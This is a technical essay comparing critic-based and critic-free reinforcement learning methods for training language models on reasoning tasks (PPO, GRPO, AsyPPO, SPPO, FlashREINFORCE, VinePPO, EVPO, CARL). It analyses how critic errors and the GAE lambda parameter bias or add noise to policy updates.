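On a 14-billion-parameter policy, a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic failed, but two worked. Two 4-billion-parameter critics did best and beat GRPO by about 3 points on average across four mathematics benchmarks. Compared with PPO with a full-size critic, AsyPPO reduced peak memory by about 20% and shortened each training step by around 20 seconds. By the 16-byte rule, replacing a 14-billion-parameter critic with two of 1.7 billion should cut the memory for parameters and optimiser data by 38%. The measured saving is smaller because peak memory also includes things that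 don't shrink with the critic, such as the policy's activations.

AsyPPO's 3-point lead over GRPO comes partly from better value estimates and partly from using the disagreement between its critics to change the policy's training. It ignores the advantages at the 20% of positions where the critics agree most, on the theory that there is little left to learn there. It also gives the policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied, except at the 20% of positions where the critics disagree most. In separate tests on smaller models, these two changes raised scores by about 6 and 7 points, respectively.

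AsyPPO doesn't save on group sampling either, though its critic needs fewer resources. It has to sample several answers to each prompt because it splits them, and 32 per prompt worked best.

### SPPO: a critic that reads only the prompt

*SPPO* takes the opposite approach, keeping a critic in order to get rid of the group. Its critic predicts the chance of success from the prompt alone, and every token of the answer receives the same advantage:

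Â = R − V̂(prompt)

The critic thus replaces GRPO's group mean, so the policy needs to generate only one answer per prompt. The critic is also easier to train, because it learns one prediction from each result instead of thousands.

The experiments used two reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of R1. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 7-billion-parameter policy |
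|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, 8 answers per prompt | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO, full-size critic | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| SPPO, 1.5-billion-parameter critic | – | 58.6 |

With the 7-billion-parameter policy, the small critic worked at least as well as the large one and reduced peak memory by 12.8%. SPPO scored only about a point higher than GRPO, so the results are better evidence that it can match GRPO than that it is superior.

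The paper also reports that SPPO reached GRPO's best score 5.9 times faster, but this speed-up depends partly on the choice of batch size. The scripts used the same number of prompts per step for both methods, 512 for the larger policy. SPPO generated one answer per prompt, or 512 per step, while GRPO generated eight, or 4,096 per step. With 64 prompts per step, GRPO would also have generated 512 answers, and its steps would have been much faster.

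SPPO's critic is not very accurate, even though its task is simple. On 200 prompts, its predictions correlated at 0.64 with success rates measured from 64 answers per prompt. It predicted about 0.5 for prompts that the policy almost never solved and about 0.8 for those it almost always solved. A group of eight answers would give baselines close to 0 and 1 for these prompts. With SPPO, each failure on a prompt that the policy almost never solves still has an advantage of about −0.5, which adds noise to the update but no bias.

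SPPO also loses the main benefit of a critic because, like GRPO, it gives a correct line and the mistake after it the same credit.

### FlashREINFORCE: neither a critic nor a group

In November 2026, *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA) removed both the critic and the group of answers per prompt. The policy wrote one answer to each of 128 prompts, and the mean reward of the whole batch served as the baseline. This baseline takes almost no compute and lets each answer enter training as soon as it is finished.

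A batch-mean baseline ignores how hard each prompt is. If half the prompts are trivial and half are impossible, the mean reward is 0.5. Every answer then gets an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, even though answers to the same prompt all did equally well. A group mean, taken over the answers to one prompt, would correctly give them all an advantage of zero.

Earlier researchers had also found batch means unstable. Hu and colleagues trace this instability to answer length. Failed answers are often longer than correct ones, and many training programs weight every token equally, so a 4,000-token failure counts four times as much as a 1,000-token success. FlashREINFORCE averages over the tokens of each answer first, which gives every answer the same weight. When the researchers switched a stable run back to equal weight per token, the average answer grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens within about 150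 updates, and the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 19% to 45%.

FlashREINFORCE also discards an answer if the probabilities of its tokens have changed too much, on average, since the policy generated it. After about 5,900 updates to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on two years of AIME problems was 33.7% with this filter and 30.6% without it.

The most informative experiment compared the batch mean, using 128 prompts with one answer each, against the group mean, using 32 prompts with four answers each. Everything else was the same, including the improvements to the loss. Over about 4,000 updates, the batch mean led by 0.43 points on average, but the group mean led by 0.22 points in the later evaluations. Both gaps are smaller than the typical change from one evaluation to the next.

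The choice of problems favoured the batch mean. The model could initially solve each one between 20% and 80% of the time. If the success rates were spread evenly over that range, differences between problems would account for only 12% of the variance in rewards. A group mean computed from three other answers would add more variance than that through its own error. Problems that weren't filtered this way would favour the group mean more.

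Hu and colleagues also compared FlashREINFORCE with published GRPO results on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Using half as many answers, FlashREINFORCE averaged 38.0 on five benchmarks, against 36.3 for GRPO. The lead comes entirely from OlympiadBench, where it scored 34.5 against 24.9. On the other four, GRPO averaged about 0.3 points higher.

The method also works on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. With a Python tool, the model averaged 67.1 on three benchmarks when trained with this method, against 60.3 when trained with GRPO on the same number of answers. GRPO did not have the improved loss, so the result supports the whole recipe rather than the use of single answers in particular.

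### When each side is cheaper

| Method | Critic | Answers per prompt | Can credit differ between tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Usually as large as the policy | One or more | Yes |
| GRPO | None | Several, often 8 or 16 | No |
| AsyPPO | Two small ones | 32 worked best | Yes |
| SPPO | One, which can be small | One | No |
| FlashREINFORCE | None | One | No |

A full-size critic doubles the arithmetic per answer, so it reduces total arithmetic only if it helps the policy learn as much from fewer than half as many answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic for a 7-billion-parameter policy adds only about 21%, which 18% fewer answers would offset. Offsetting the added training time takes an even smaller reduction in answers, because generating them takes so long.

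GRPO tends to be more efficient when memory is scarce, answers are short and of similar length, and most prompts are neither trivial nor impossible. It also suits short training runs, in which a critic's warm-up would take a large share of the time. A critic makes more sense for long tasks of unpredictable length, such as multi-turn tool use. It is also an option when a task can't be repeated, and it takes less compute per run if developers can reuse it in later runs.

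FlashREINFORCE avoids groups without training a second model, so avoiding groups is now a weaker reason to use a critic. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a critic may still do better on some tasks, for example by identifying which turns of a long interaction contributed to success. A critic is worth training only if it assigns credit within an answer better than a single number for the whole answer does, which requires accurate predictions partway through the answer.

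## How accurate critics are, and why long reasoning makes them worse

Critics tested on reasoning tasks can often distinguish easy problems from hard ones. They are much worse at distinguishing good steps from bad ones within the same answer, though that ability is the main advantage a critic could have over a group mean. A study may miss this weakness, depending on how it measures accuracy.

### Three ways to measure accuracy

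The most direct measure of a critic's accuracy is its mean error. Researchers estimate the true values of many prefixes by sampling continuations, then average the gap between those values and the critic's predictions. This takes a lot of compute, and the mean error can be small when the differences between predictions are wrong, or large when they are right. On a scale from 0 to 1, most steps change the chance of success by less than 0.1, so a critic with a mean error of 0.1 can easily get the sign of a change wrong. A critic that overrates every prefix by 0.2 has twice the mean error, but the differences between its predictions are all correct.

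In a ranking test, researchers sample several possible next steps from the same prefix and check whether the critic gives its highest prediction to the step with the highest true value. The test doesn't measure how large the critic's errors are, and if all the steps are about equally good, picking the best one is a matter of chance.

Explained variance is the cheapest measure, because it needs only the rewards that training produces anyway:

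explained variance = 1 − Var(R − V̂(sₜ)) / Var(R)

A critic that predicts the same number everywhere has an explained variance of 0, and a critic that does worse than that has a negative one. A critic can have a high explained variance and still be completely unable to assign credit within an answer. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, and predicts 0.9 or 0.1 at every token, has an explained variance of 0.64. But its prediction never changes during an answer, so it can't tell a correct line from a mistake.

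Even a perfect critic usually scores below 1, because the reward also depends on what the policy writes next. If the policy succeeds half the time from every prefix, a perfect critic predicts 0.5 everywhere and scores 0. Some researchers replace R in the formula with the true value, so that a perfect critic scores 1. Their scores are not comparable with scores based on rewards.

### VinePPO: high explained variance, poor ranking

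In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran the first systematic test of critics on reasoning tasks, published at a conference in 2025. They trained two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Answers could be up to 1,024 tokens long. To estimate the true values, they split each answer into reasoning steps and sampled 256 continuations from each step, which keeps the standard error to at most about 0.03.

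For the 7B model on MATH, the critic's mean error was 0.11. It often gave high predictions to nearly hopeless prefixes and low predictions to promising ones. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65% during training. GRPO's group mean was off by 0.15 on average, so the critic was still the more accurate baseline.

The critic did far worse at ranking. Given five possible next steps, it picked the best one about as often as random guessing would for most of training, and improved only slightly. Yet its explained variance against true values was 0.7 to 0.9 across the tasks, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign that they had trained it properly.

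This is probably because most of the variation in true values lies between problems, or between answers already going well or badly. Five next steps from the same prefix share both the problem and the work so far. Some of those steps were probably equally good, in which case the ranking test understates the critic's accuracy. But estimates from just nine sampled continuations found the best step much more often than the critic did, which suggests that many of the differences were real.

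The critic's error also grew as answers progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorisation, while later steps are more varied and require it to generalise. Their experiments with sampling temperature, which makes the policy's answers more varied when raised, are consistent with this explanation. PPO did not benefit from higher temperatures and broke down at the highest one, while the same training without a critic learned faster.

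### What replacing the critic gained and cost

VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with value estimates from nine continuations sampled at the start of each step, and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. Every token in a step receives the same advantage, which is the change in the estimated chance of success across that step. The policy does not train on the continuations.

| Model and dataset | Before training | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
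|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3% | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5% | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

More continuations gave better results. With the smaller model on MATH, accuracy was 19.9% with one continuation per step, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. A single continuation can only return 0 or 1, but it still beat the critic's 18.1% on MATH and matched the critic on GSM8K.

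The extra sampling lengthened each training step on MATH from 80 seconds to 380 for the small model and from 312 to 583 for the large one. But VinePPO took far fewer steps to reach PPO's best accuracy, so it got there in a third of the time for the small model and two thirds for the large one. It also saved the 112 GB of memory that the 7B critic and its optimiser required.

These savings may not carry over to long reasoning. If answers are ten times longer and have ten times as many steps, the sampling starts from ten times as many points and each continuation is about ten times longer. It then takes roughly 100 times as much compute.

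PPO and VinePPO differed in how they used values as well as in how accurately they estimated them, although Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that only the estimation differed and that the comparison therefore isolates the effect of better credit. Their PPO runs used λ = 1, the best setting they found, so the critic was only a baseline. VinePPO subtracts each value from the next one, as GAE does at λ = 0. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate credit for each step adds several points, but weaker evidence that the critic's poor ranking harmed PPO, which did not use the critic to compare steps.

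A baseline only has to be roughly right, which also helps explain how PPO beat GRPO in all four comparisons with a critic that ranked steps so badly. PPO also had a tuning advantage, because Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned many of PPO's settings and then reused the values for GRPO, adjusting only the penalty for drifting from the original model.

### EVPO: when a constant is the better baseline

A sufficiently bad critic is worse than no critic. To find the point at which this happens, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026, *EVPO*) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. The critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 of 500 training steps. During this period, the policy's gradients were unusually large, and its success rate was low and unstable.

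A poor critic and a poor policy might occur together only because both are early in training, so Pan and colleagues also tested whether making the critic worse harms the policy. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into holes, they trained a policy and critic until performance levelled off, then added random noise to each of the critic's predictions and continued training. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, compared with an average prediction of about 0.5. More noise made the policy worse, and at a standard deviation of 10 it collapsed.

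The opposite change, replacing the critic with the mean reward for the first 50 steps on Sokoban or the first 25 on FrozenLake, made learning faster and steadier. Training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand had a similar effect.

Their proof puts the break-even point at an explained variance of exactly zero. It divides the variation in rewards into three parts:

- S is the variance of the true values across prefixes.
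- N is the variance that remains because the policy may succeed or fail from the same prefix.
- E is the variance of the critic's errors.

With a constant baseline, the advantages have a variance of S + N, because the baseline ignores all differences between prefixes. With a critic as the baseline, S drops out and the critic's errors take its place, giving E + N. The critic therefore reduces noise only if E is smaller than S. Substituting both sums into the formula for explained variance gives

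explained variance = 1 − (E + N) / (S + N) = (S − E) / (S + N)

The denominator is always positive, so explained variance is positive exactly when the critic is the less noisy baseline.

For example, if half of the prefixes have a true value of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, then S is 0.09, N is 0.16, and the advantages have a variance of 0.25 under a constant baseline.

| Standard deviation of the critic's errors | Explained variance | Variance of the advantages |
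|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | −0.28 | 0.32 |

The best possible score here is 0.36, so an explained variance of 0.20 is respectable.

The proof assumes that the critic's errors are unrelated to chance variation in the reward of the sampled answer. This holds for new answers but not for answers the critic has already trained on. The proof also assumes λ = 1. At lower values of λ, the critic can also bias the advantages, so a positive explained variance no longer guarantees that the critic helps.

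When explained variance falls below zero, a constant is a better baseline than the critic, but training can continue well below that point. In FrozenLake, noise with a standard deviation of 1 has at least three times the variance of the rewards, enough to push explained variance below −2. The policy got worse at that noise level but collapsed completely only at a standard deviation of 10. Pan and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they call zero the "performance collapse boundary".

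### Switching the critic on and off

The EVPO method applies this result during training. For each prompt, it calculates explained variance from the group of sampled answers. If explained variance is positive, EVPO uses the critic as the baseline. Otherwise, it uses the group's mean reward. In theory, a weighted blend of the two would be even better, but the right weights depend on the true values, which are unknown.

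| Task | Before training | GRPO | PPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 13.9% | 15.6% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 13.3% | 23.4% | 61.1% | 68.4% |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 2.5% | 14.3% | 25.2% | 30.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 33.2% | 37.9% | 37.3% | 41.6% |

These are the best success rates each method reached during training, measured over 16 attempts at each of 32 test problems. EVPO's 3.7-point lead over GRPO in mathematics therefore amounts to about one problem. Its lead on Sokoban is much more convincing, even over the 45.5% reached by a PPO variant that filters out uninformative answers.

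On Sokoban, WebShop and mathematics, EVPO rejected the critic often at first and less often later, as expected if the critic was improving. On FrozenLake, this trend reversed around step 80, when the policy stopped making progress. Pan and colleagues also tried switching thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but zero worked best.

EVPO's guarantee applies to the exact explained variance, but the method estimates it from a small group of answers, so it will sometimes choose the wrong baseline. EVPO also needs as much memory as PPO, because the critic has to keep training even when it isn't used as the baseline.

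The bad start on Sokoban happened because the critic was new. Long answers cannot explain it, since a game lasts at most ten moves over five turns.

### CARL: a critic that improves during training

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) reports a much better critic in a setting that makes prediction easier. Its method, CARL, trains models to answer questions with a search engine and Python. The critic predicts success only where the text changes substantially, such as after a tool returns its output or after the model summarises that output, rather than at every token. These points divide an answer into at most 15 segments.

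After a warm-up phase, explained variance on new answers rose from 0.52 to 0.79 over 500 training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.48 to 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter model. These scores are measured against actual rewards, so they are more impressive than similar scores measured against true values.

They also average over easy and difficult predictions. After warm-up, the 7B critic had a mean squared error of 0.179 on predictions made before the model had written anything. Because the model answered about half of the questions correctly, this error corresponds to an explained variance of only about 0.28, so most of the critic's predictive power must have come from later points in the answer.

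Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the critic's predictions moved in the right direction within an answer. For 300 tool calls, an annotator judged whether the output contained the needed fact and whether the model's summary kept it. The prediction rose in 79.4% of cases where the summary kept the fact and fell in 72.1% of cases where the summary lost it. The standard critic that Wang and colleagues tested got the direction right only about half the time, but their test used mathematical answers, where many changes are much smaller and less visible than losing the one fact that answers a question.

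These predictions were useful in training. CARL uses λ = 0, so the credit for every segment except the last comes entirely from the critic. With the 3B model, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.0% at λ = 0 and 40.9% at λ = 1. The location of the segment boundaries also mattered, because placing the same number at random tokens reduced accuracy to 42.2%.

CARL began to outperform ordinary PPO when explained variance reached about 0.60, around step 100 for the larger model and step 150 for the smaller one. That is far above EVPO's break-even point of zero, but the two methods use the critic differently. A critic used as a baseline only has to predict better than a constant, whereas at λ = 0 the difference between two of its predictions has to be right, which requires more accuracy. The 0.60 figure is only an observation from these runs, and many other things also change during training.

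### Why long reasoning is harder to predict

A long mathematical answer lacks CARL's convenient boundaries, and the single reward at the end is weak evidence about small steps. Suppose a type of step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. It would take about 800 results from prefixes with the step and 800 from prefixes without it for that difference to be twice its standard error. If the step raised the chance from 20% to 80%, about four of each would be enough. A critic can pool evidence from similar prefixes, but it first has to learn which ones are similar.

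Large changes in value cause a different problem. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, argue that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, while the true value can drop sharply after a single logical error. The prefixes just before and after the error are almost identical, so the critic may give them almost the same value. Their paper contains no experiments, but the critic that Wang and colleagues tested missed such a drop at the false claim in the trigonometry answer. To predict the drop, the critic would have had to detect the error in a single forward pass.

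The critic also has to keep learning as the policy changes and begins to write new kinds of answers. Shao and Cheng suggest that it may forget the values of prefixes it no longer sees. Still, the critics in VinePPO and CARL both became more accurate while their policies were changing. A critic initialized from a reward model also starts with that model's biases.

### Does revision make the outcome unpredictable?

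*DeepSeek-R1* gives another reason in arguing for GRPO. The longer an answer is, the more likely the policy is to reflect on its work and revise it. Early text may later turn out to be wrong or irrelevant, so DeepSeek considers it even less feasible to predict the reward from a partial answer. The supplement containing this argument reports no measurements of the critic's accuracy.

The true value remains well defined when the policy can revise its reasoning, because the average over possible continuations already includes its corrections. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time from a correct prefix. After a mistake, it corrects itself 70% of the time and then has the same 90% chance of success; otherwise it fails. The value after the mistake is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A critic that predicts 0.63 has no error, although it cannot predict whether this particular answer will recover.

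DeepSeek's argument still has some merit, because revision brings the values closer together, which reduces both how much a critic can help and how large its errors can be before it stops helping. If the policy never noticed its mistakes, the two values would be 0.9 and 0, and with equal numbers of each prefix a perfect critic would have an explained variance of about 0.82. With revision, the values are 0.9 and 0.63, and a perfect critic's explained variance is only about 0.10. By the reasoning in EVPO, a critic then beats a constant only if the standard deviation of its errors is below 0.135, compared with 0.45 without revision.

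A policy's ability to recover from mistakes also makes the value harder to learn. The critic has to detect a mistake, which would be enough if every mistake were fatal, and also estimate how likely that particular policy is to notice it. The text so far may contain few clues about that likelihood.

Revision is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor ranking in VinePPO, however. The answers were at most 1,024 tokens long and came from models first trained to imitate the datasets' written solutions, which usually go straight to the answer. The critic's ranking was still poor, so long reasoning probably worsens a problem that already exists in short answers.

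A model's tendency to revise also changes during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer answers and reflected more as training went on. A critic trained alongside such a policy would learn from early answers that mistakes usually lead to a wrong final answer. If it adapted too slowly, it would consistently underrate prefixes containing mistakes that the policy has since learned to correct.

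## When critic errors misdirect the policy, and when they only add noise

When a critic underrates recoverable mistakes, its errors only add noise to the policy update if λ is 1. At lower values of λ, they can also change the update's average direction, but only if they differ between the continuations the policy is choosing from.

### What an error adds to the expected advantage

Write the critic's prediction as the true value plus an error e:

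V̂(sₜ) = V(sₜ) + e(sₜ)

A finished answer has no error, because its actual reward takes the place of a prediction. Substituting this sum into GAE splits the estimate into a part that comes from the true values and a part that comes from the errors. The first part averages to the true advantage at every λ. In the second part, each later error appears twice. For example, e(sₜ₊₁) enters with weight 1 as the prediction after the current token, and with weight −λ as the prediction before the next one, which leaves 1 − λ. On fresh rollouts, which the critic has not trained on, the average over everything that could follow yₜ is

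E[Âₜ] = A(sₜ, yₜ) − e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) · Σₗ λˡ⁻¹ · E[e(sₜ₊ₗ)]

where l runs from 1 to the last prefix before the answer ends.

The current error, e(sₜ), is the same whichever token the policy writes, so it acts as a baseline and cancels from the average update. Venkatraman and colleagues give a general condition for this cancellation. A baseline can use any information, even a reference solution hidden from the policy, as long as it is independent of the current token given the prefix. Later errors don't meet this condition because every later prefix contains the current token.

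The last term puts most of its weight on errors within the effective horizon. Far from the end of an answer, it is therefore roughly the critic's average error over the next 20 tokens at λ = 0.95, or the next 1,000 at λ = 0.999. The term is zero at λ = 1. When λ is below 1, PPO favours tokens that lead to prefixes the critic overrates and disfavours those that lead to prefixes it underrates.

### Finish now or check first

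Suppose the policy has worked out a result and can either state it now or check it first. Stating it now succeeds 50% of the time, and the critic correctly predicts 0.5. Checking first takes 200 more tokens and succeeds 70% of the time, but the critic predicts 0.3 throughout the check, perhaps because an earlier version of the policy rarely succeeded once it started checking.

For finishing, GAE's blend of later predictions and the real result averages 0.5 at every λ. For checking, the real result has a weight of λ²⁰⁰, so the blend averages

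0.3 · (1 − λ²⁰⁰) + 0.7 · λ²⁰⁰ = 0.3 + 0.4 · λ²⁰⁰

| λ | Weight on the real result | Average blend for checking | Option that PPO favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.004% | 0.30 | Finishing |
| 0.99 | 13% | 0.35 | Finishing |
| 0.9965 | 50% | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.999 | 82% | 0.63 | Checking |
| 1 | 100% | 0.70 | Checking |

The preference flips when λ²⁰⁰ = 1/2. This happens at λ ≈ 0.9965, an effective horizon of about 290 tokens. If checking took 2,000 tokens instead of 200, λ would have to exceed 0.99965.

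If the policy starts by choosing each option half the time, the prefix has a true value of 0.6. If the critic predicts that value correctly and λ is 0.95, the average advantages are −0.1 for finishing and −0.3 for checking. PPO pushes down the probability of both options, but it pushes checking down more, so finishing becomes more likely. If the critic never improved, training would lower the success rate from 60% to 50%, even though always checking would raise it to 70%.

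The critic's error of 0.4 can reverse the preference because it is larger than the true gap of 0.2 between the options. If the critic had rated checking at 0.55, PPO would have favoured checking at every λ, though less strongly at lower values. Most gaps in real answers are much smaller than 0.2, so a smaller error can reverse the preference.

### Testing the claim that any critic is safe

The checking example contradicts the claim by Yuan and colleagues, who proposed VC-PPO, that the policy can use any critic in GAE without adding bias. Their final expression still includes the critic's predictions at later prefixes. At λ = 0.95, the value they suggest for the policy, the expression therefore gives 0.50 for finishing and 0.30 for checking.

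A critic that predicts 0 everywhere is an even simpler counterexample. The blend is then λⁿR, so with λ = 0.95, a correct answer contributes 36% of its reward when it is 20 tokens away and 0.6% when it is 100 tokens away. PPO would favour the shorter of two continuations that are equally likely to succeed, although the reward doesn't depend on length.

When the critic is trained with a λ of 1 and the policy with a lower λ, the only bias comes from the critic's remaining errors, not from the difference in λ itself.

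### Reward shaping

The same result follows from an older theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner. A badly chosen bonus can make it worthwhile to collect the bonus instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of bonus never changes which policy is best. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state and rewards each move by the change in potential. Without discounting, the bonus is

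Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Over a whole answer, these bonuses add up to the final potential minus the prompt's potential, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the final potential must be zero. Shaping then shifts the total reward of every answer to the prompt by the same amount. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single moves can still earn a positive bonus, even when the learner is going round in circles. Later negative bonuses cancel any such gain.

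Schulman and colleagues observed that the residuals in GAE are rewards shaped in this way, with the critic's predictions as the potential. At λ = 1 the theorem therefore applies to any critic, however inaccurate. In the example above, a policy that starts to check immediately loses 0.3, because the prediction drops from 0.6 to 0.3. When the answer is finished, it gains an average of 0.4, so the total is the true advantage of +0.1.

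If λ is 0.95, the loss still counts in full, but the gain comes 200 tokens later and almost disappears. Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires the bonus and the sum of rewards to use the same discount. GAE calculates the bonus without a discount and then discounts the sum by λ. One can split the bonus to see what the mismatch leaves behind:

V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ) = [λV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)] + (1 − λ)V̂(sₜ₊₁)

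The part in square brackets is the correct shaping bonus for a discount of λ, so it cancels over the answer. The rest is an additional reward that no later term cancels. At λ = 0.95, this reward is effectively 5% of the critic's next prediction at each token.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) analysed this modified problem in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the critic with a heuristic, a fixed guess at the best achievable value of each state. They proved that the modification causes no bias if λ is 1 or if the heuristic is exactly right. Otherwise, underrating states on the best policy's path and overrating states that the learned policy visits both contribute to their upper bound on the bias. The checking example is a case of underrating.

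They also show that a suitably pessimistic heuristic removes the overrating term, leaving little bias if the data cover the best policy's path well. But pessimism doesn't protect a good option that the data cover poorly. An ordinary PPO critic has no built-in pessimism, and it estimates the value of the current policy instead of the best one.

A critic's accuracy also matters less than whether it ranks states in the right order. Cheng and colleagues tested two heuristics on a chain of ten states where the best policy always moves right. They took one from the value function of a random policy and the other from that of a short-sighted policy, which earned more from the starting state. With λ at 0.5, the random policy's values led to the best policy because they rose and fell in the same places as the true optimal values. The short-sighted policy's values did not, so finding the best policy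 with them required a λ closer to 1.

Cutting a rollout short also breaks the guarantee. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that the potential of the last state then stays in the total reward, and a policy can raise that total by choosing where to stop. PPO avoids this if an answer that reaches the length limit gets a reward of 0. If the software instead uses the critic's prediction in place of the missing ending, the error in that prediction affects the policy even at λ = 1.

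### Errors that cancel and errors that build up

A critic error that is the same for every continuation doesn't change how the continuations rank. If the critic overrates a problem by 0.3 at every prefix, all the options far from the end of an answer look 0.3 better. Cheng and colleagues proved that adding a constant to the heuristic has no effect in tasks that never end, but the constant disappears when an answer ends.

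Suppose that ending the answer now and continuing for 100 tokens both succeed half the time, and that the critic overrates every unfinished answer by 0.2. At λ = 0.95, the blend of critic estimates and final reward averages almost 0.7 for continuing and 0.5 for ending, so PPO favours continuing even though it is no more likely to succeed. If the critic underrates every unfinished answer instead, PPO favours stopping. Constant errors are therefore harmless in the middle of an answer but not when the policy is deciding whether to stop.

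Errors that follow no pattern mostly add noise, even at low λ. Long prefixes almost never recur, so the policy learns from what many of them have in common. If 1,000 prefixes that contain the phrase "let me check" had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, their average error would typically be only about 0.006. But if the critic also underrated every prefix with that phrase by 0.05, averaging would not reduce that error. The worst errors are tied to something the policy can repeat, such as a phrase, a format or a type of step.

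Bias can also help. If the critic overrated checking at 0.9 instead of underrating it at 0.3, the average update at λ = 0.95 would point in the right direction and be twice as large as it should be. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves more generally that a biased update speeds up learning when the bias points with the true gradient and slows it down when the bias points against it. The policy can still improve steadily on average if the bias is small compared with the gradient.

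That condition becomes harder to meet as training goes on, because the true gradient shrinks as the policy approaches its best performance, but the bias may not. Experiments on simulated robots fit this explanation. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), lower values of λ gave faster early progress, but higher values gave better final results. Cheng and colleagues designed their method to raise λ during training for a similar reason. But on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule stayed close to 0.95, and constant values above 0.98 did worse. A moderately biased critic can therefore be useful throughout a run of limited length.

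### Which errors correct themselves

These calculations hold the critic fixed, but PPO keeps training it. If the critic's targets are the actual outcomes of new rollouts, it learns from the prefixes that the policy currently writes, which tends to correct overrating. Suppose that checking succeeds only 30% of the time but the critic predicts 0.7. At λ = 0.95, the policy starts to check more often, and 70% of the additional answers give the critic a target of 0. Once the critic's prediction falls below 0.5, PPO shifts the policy back towards finishing.

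Underrating can be more persistent. In the original example, the policy checks less and less, so the critic trains on fewer of the answers that would correct it. If each batch lowered the probability of checking by a fifth, roughly the change that PPO's clipping rewards, that probability would fall from 50% to below 5% in 11 batches. Over those batches, the critic would train on only 2.3 batches' worth of answers that include checking. If its prediction hadn't risen above 0.5 by then, later batches would contain few such answers to correct it.

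The correction also depends on how the developer trains the critic:

- A frozen critic never corrects its errors, so the policy can keep moving towards whatever it overrates.
- A critic that updates too slowly has errors as large as the change in the true values since it last caught up. These errors shrink if the policy settles down, but not if it keeps developing new habits.
- A critic trained with a low λ learns mostly from its own predictions. In the checking example, its target at the start of the 200 tokens would still be about 0.3 at λ = 0.95, even though 70% of the answers succeeded.

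Fresh results can't fully correct a critic that can't distinguish two kinds of prefix. Suppose two types of problem are equally common, and stating the result immediately succeeds 60% of the time on both. On the first type, a long check raises the chance of success to 90%. On the second, the check only repeats earlier work and uses up the available length, so the chance falls to 50%. A critic that can't distinguish the two checks minimises its squared error by predicting 0.7 for both. At λ = 0.95 the policy then learns to check on both types, since 0.7 is more than 0.6. The two types stay equally common, so the prediction stays at 0.7, with an average error of zero, and the policy keeps checking on the second type, where it shouldn't.

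### Overestimation in robot control

Critic errors have caused serious problems in other kinds of reinforcement learning, where the policy relies more directly on the critic. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) studied simulated robots trained with a critic that predicts the value of each possible action. The policy learns by adjusting its action in the direction that raises this prediction.

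Choosing the action with the highest prediction turns random errors into overestimates. If ten actions are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction is on average about 0.15 too high. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under some basic assumptions, gradually adjusting a policy to raise the critic's predictions also causes overestimation. They then tested DDPG, a widely used algorithm that trains its policy this way, on Hopper and on a two-legged walker. Its average predictions over 10,000 states were clearly too high compared with the results of 1,000 runs.

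Their most revealing experiment compared training the critic with a fixed policy and with a policy that was learning from it. The critic's training targets included its own predictions, and the researchers varied how quickly those targets followed its latest version. The predictions converged to similar values at every speed when the policy was fixed, but diverged with fast-moving targets when the policy was learning. The critic's errors therefore led to divergence only when the policy could respond to them.

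Their improved algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two predictions in the targets. Using a single critic's prediction instead cut the average return on a four-legged robot from 4,185 to 850, but made little difference on HalfCheetah. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates to overestimates because the policy avoids underrated actions, so the errors in their values don't spread through later targets. But as in the checking example, the policy may then avoid an action that is better.

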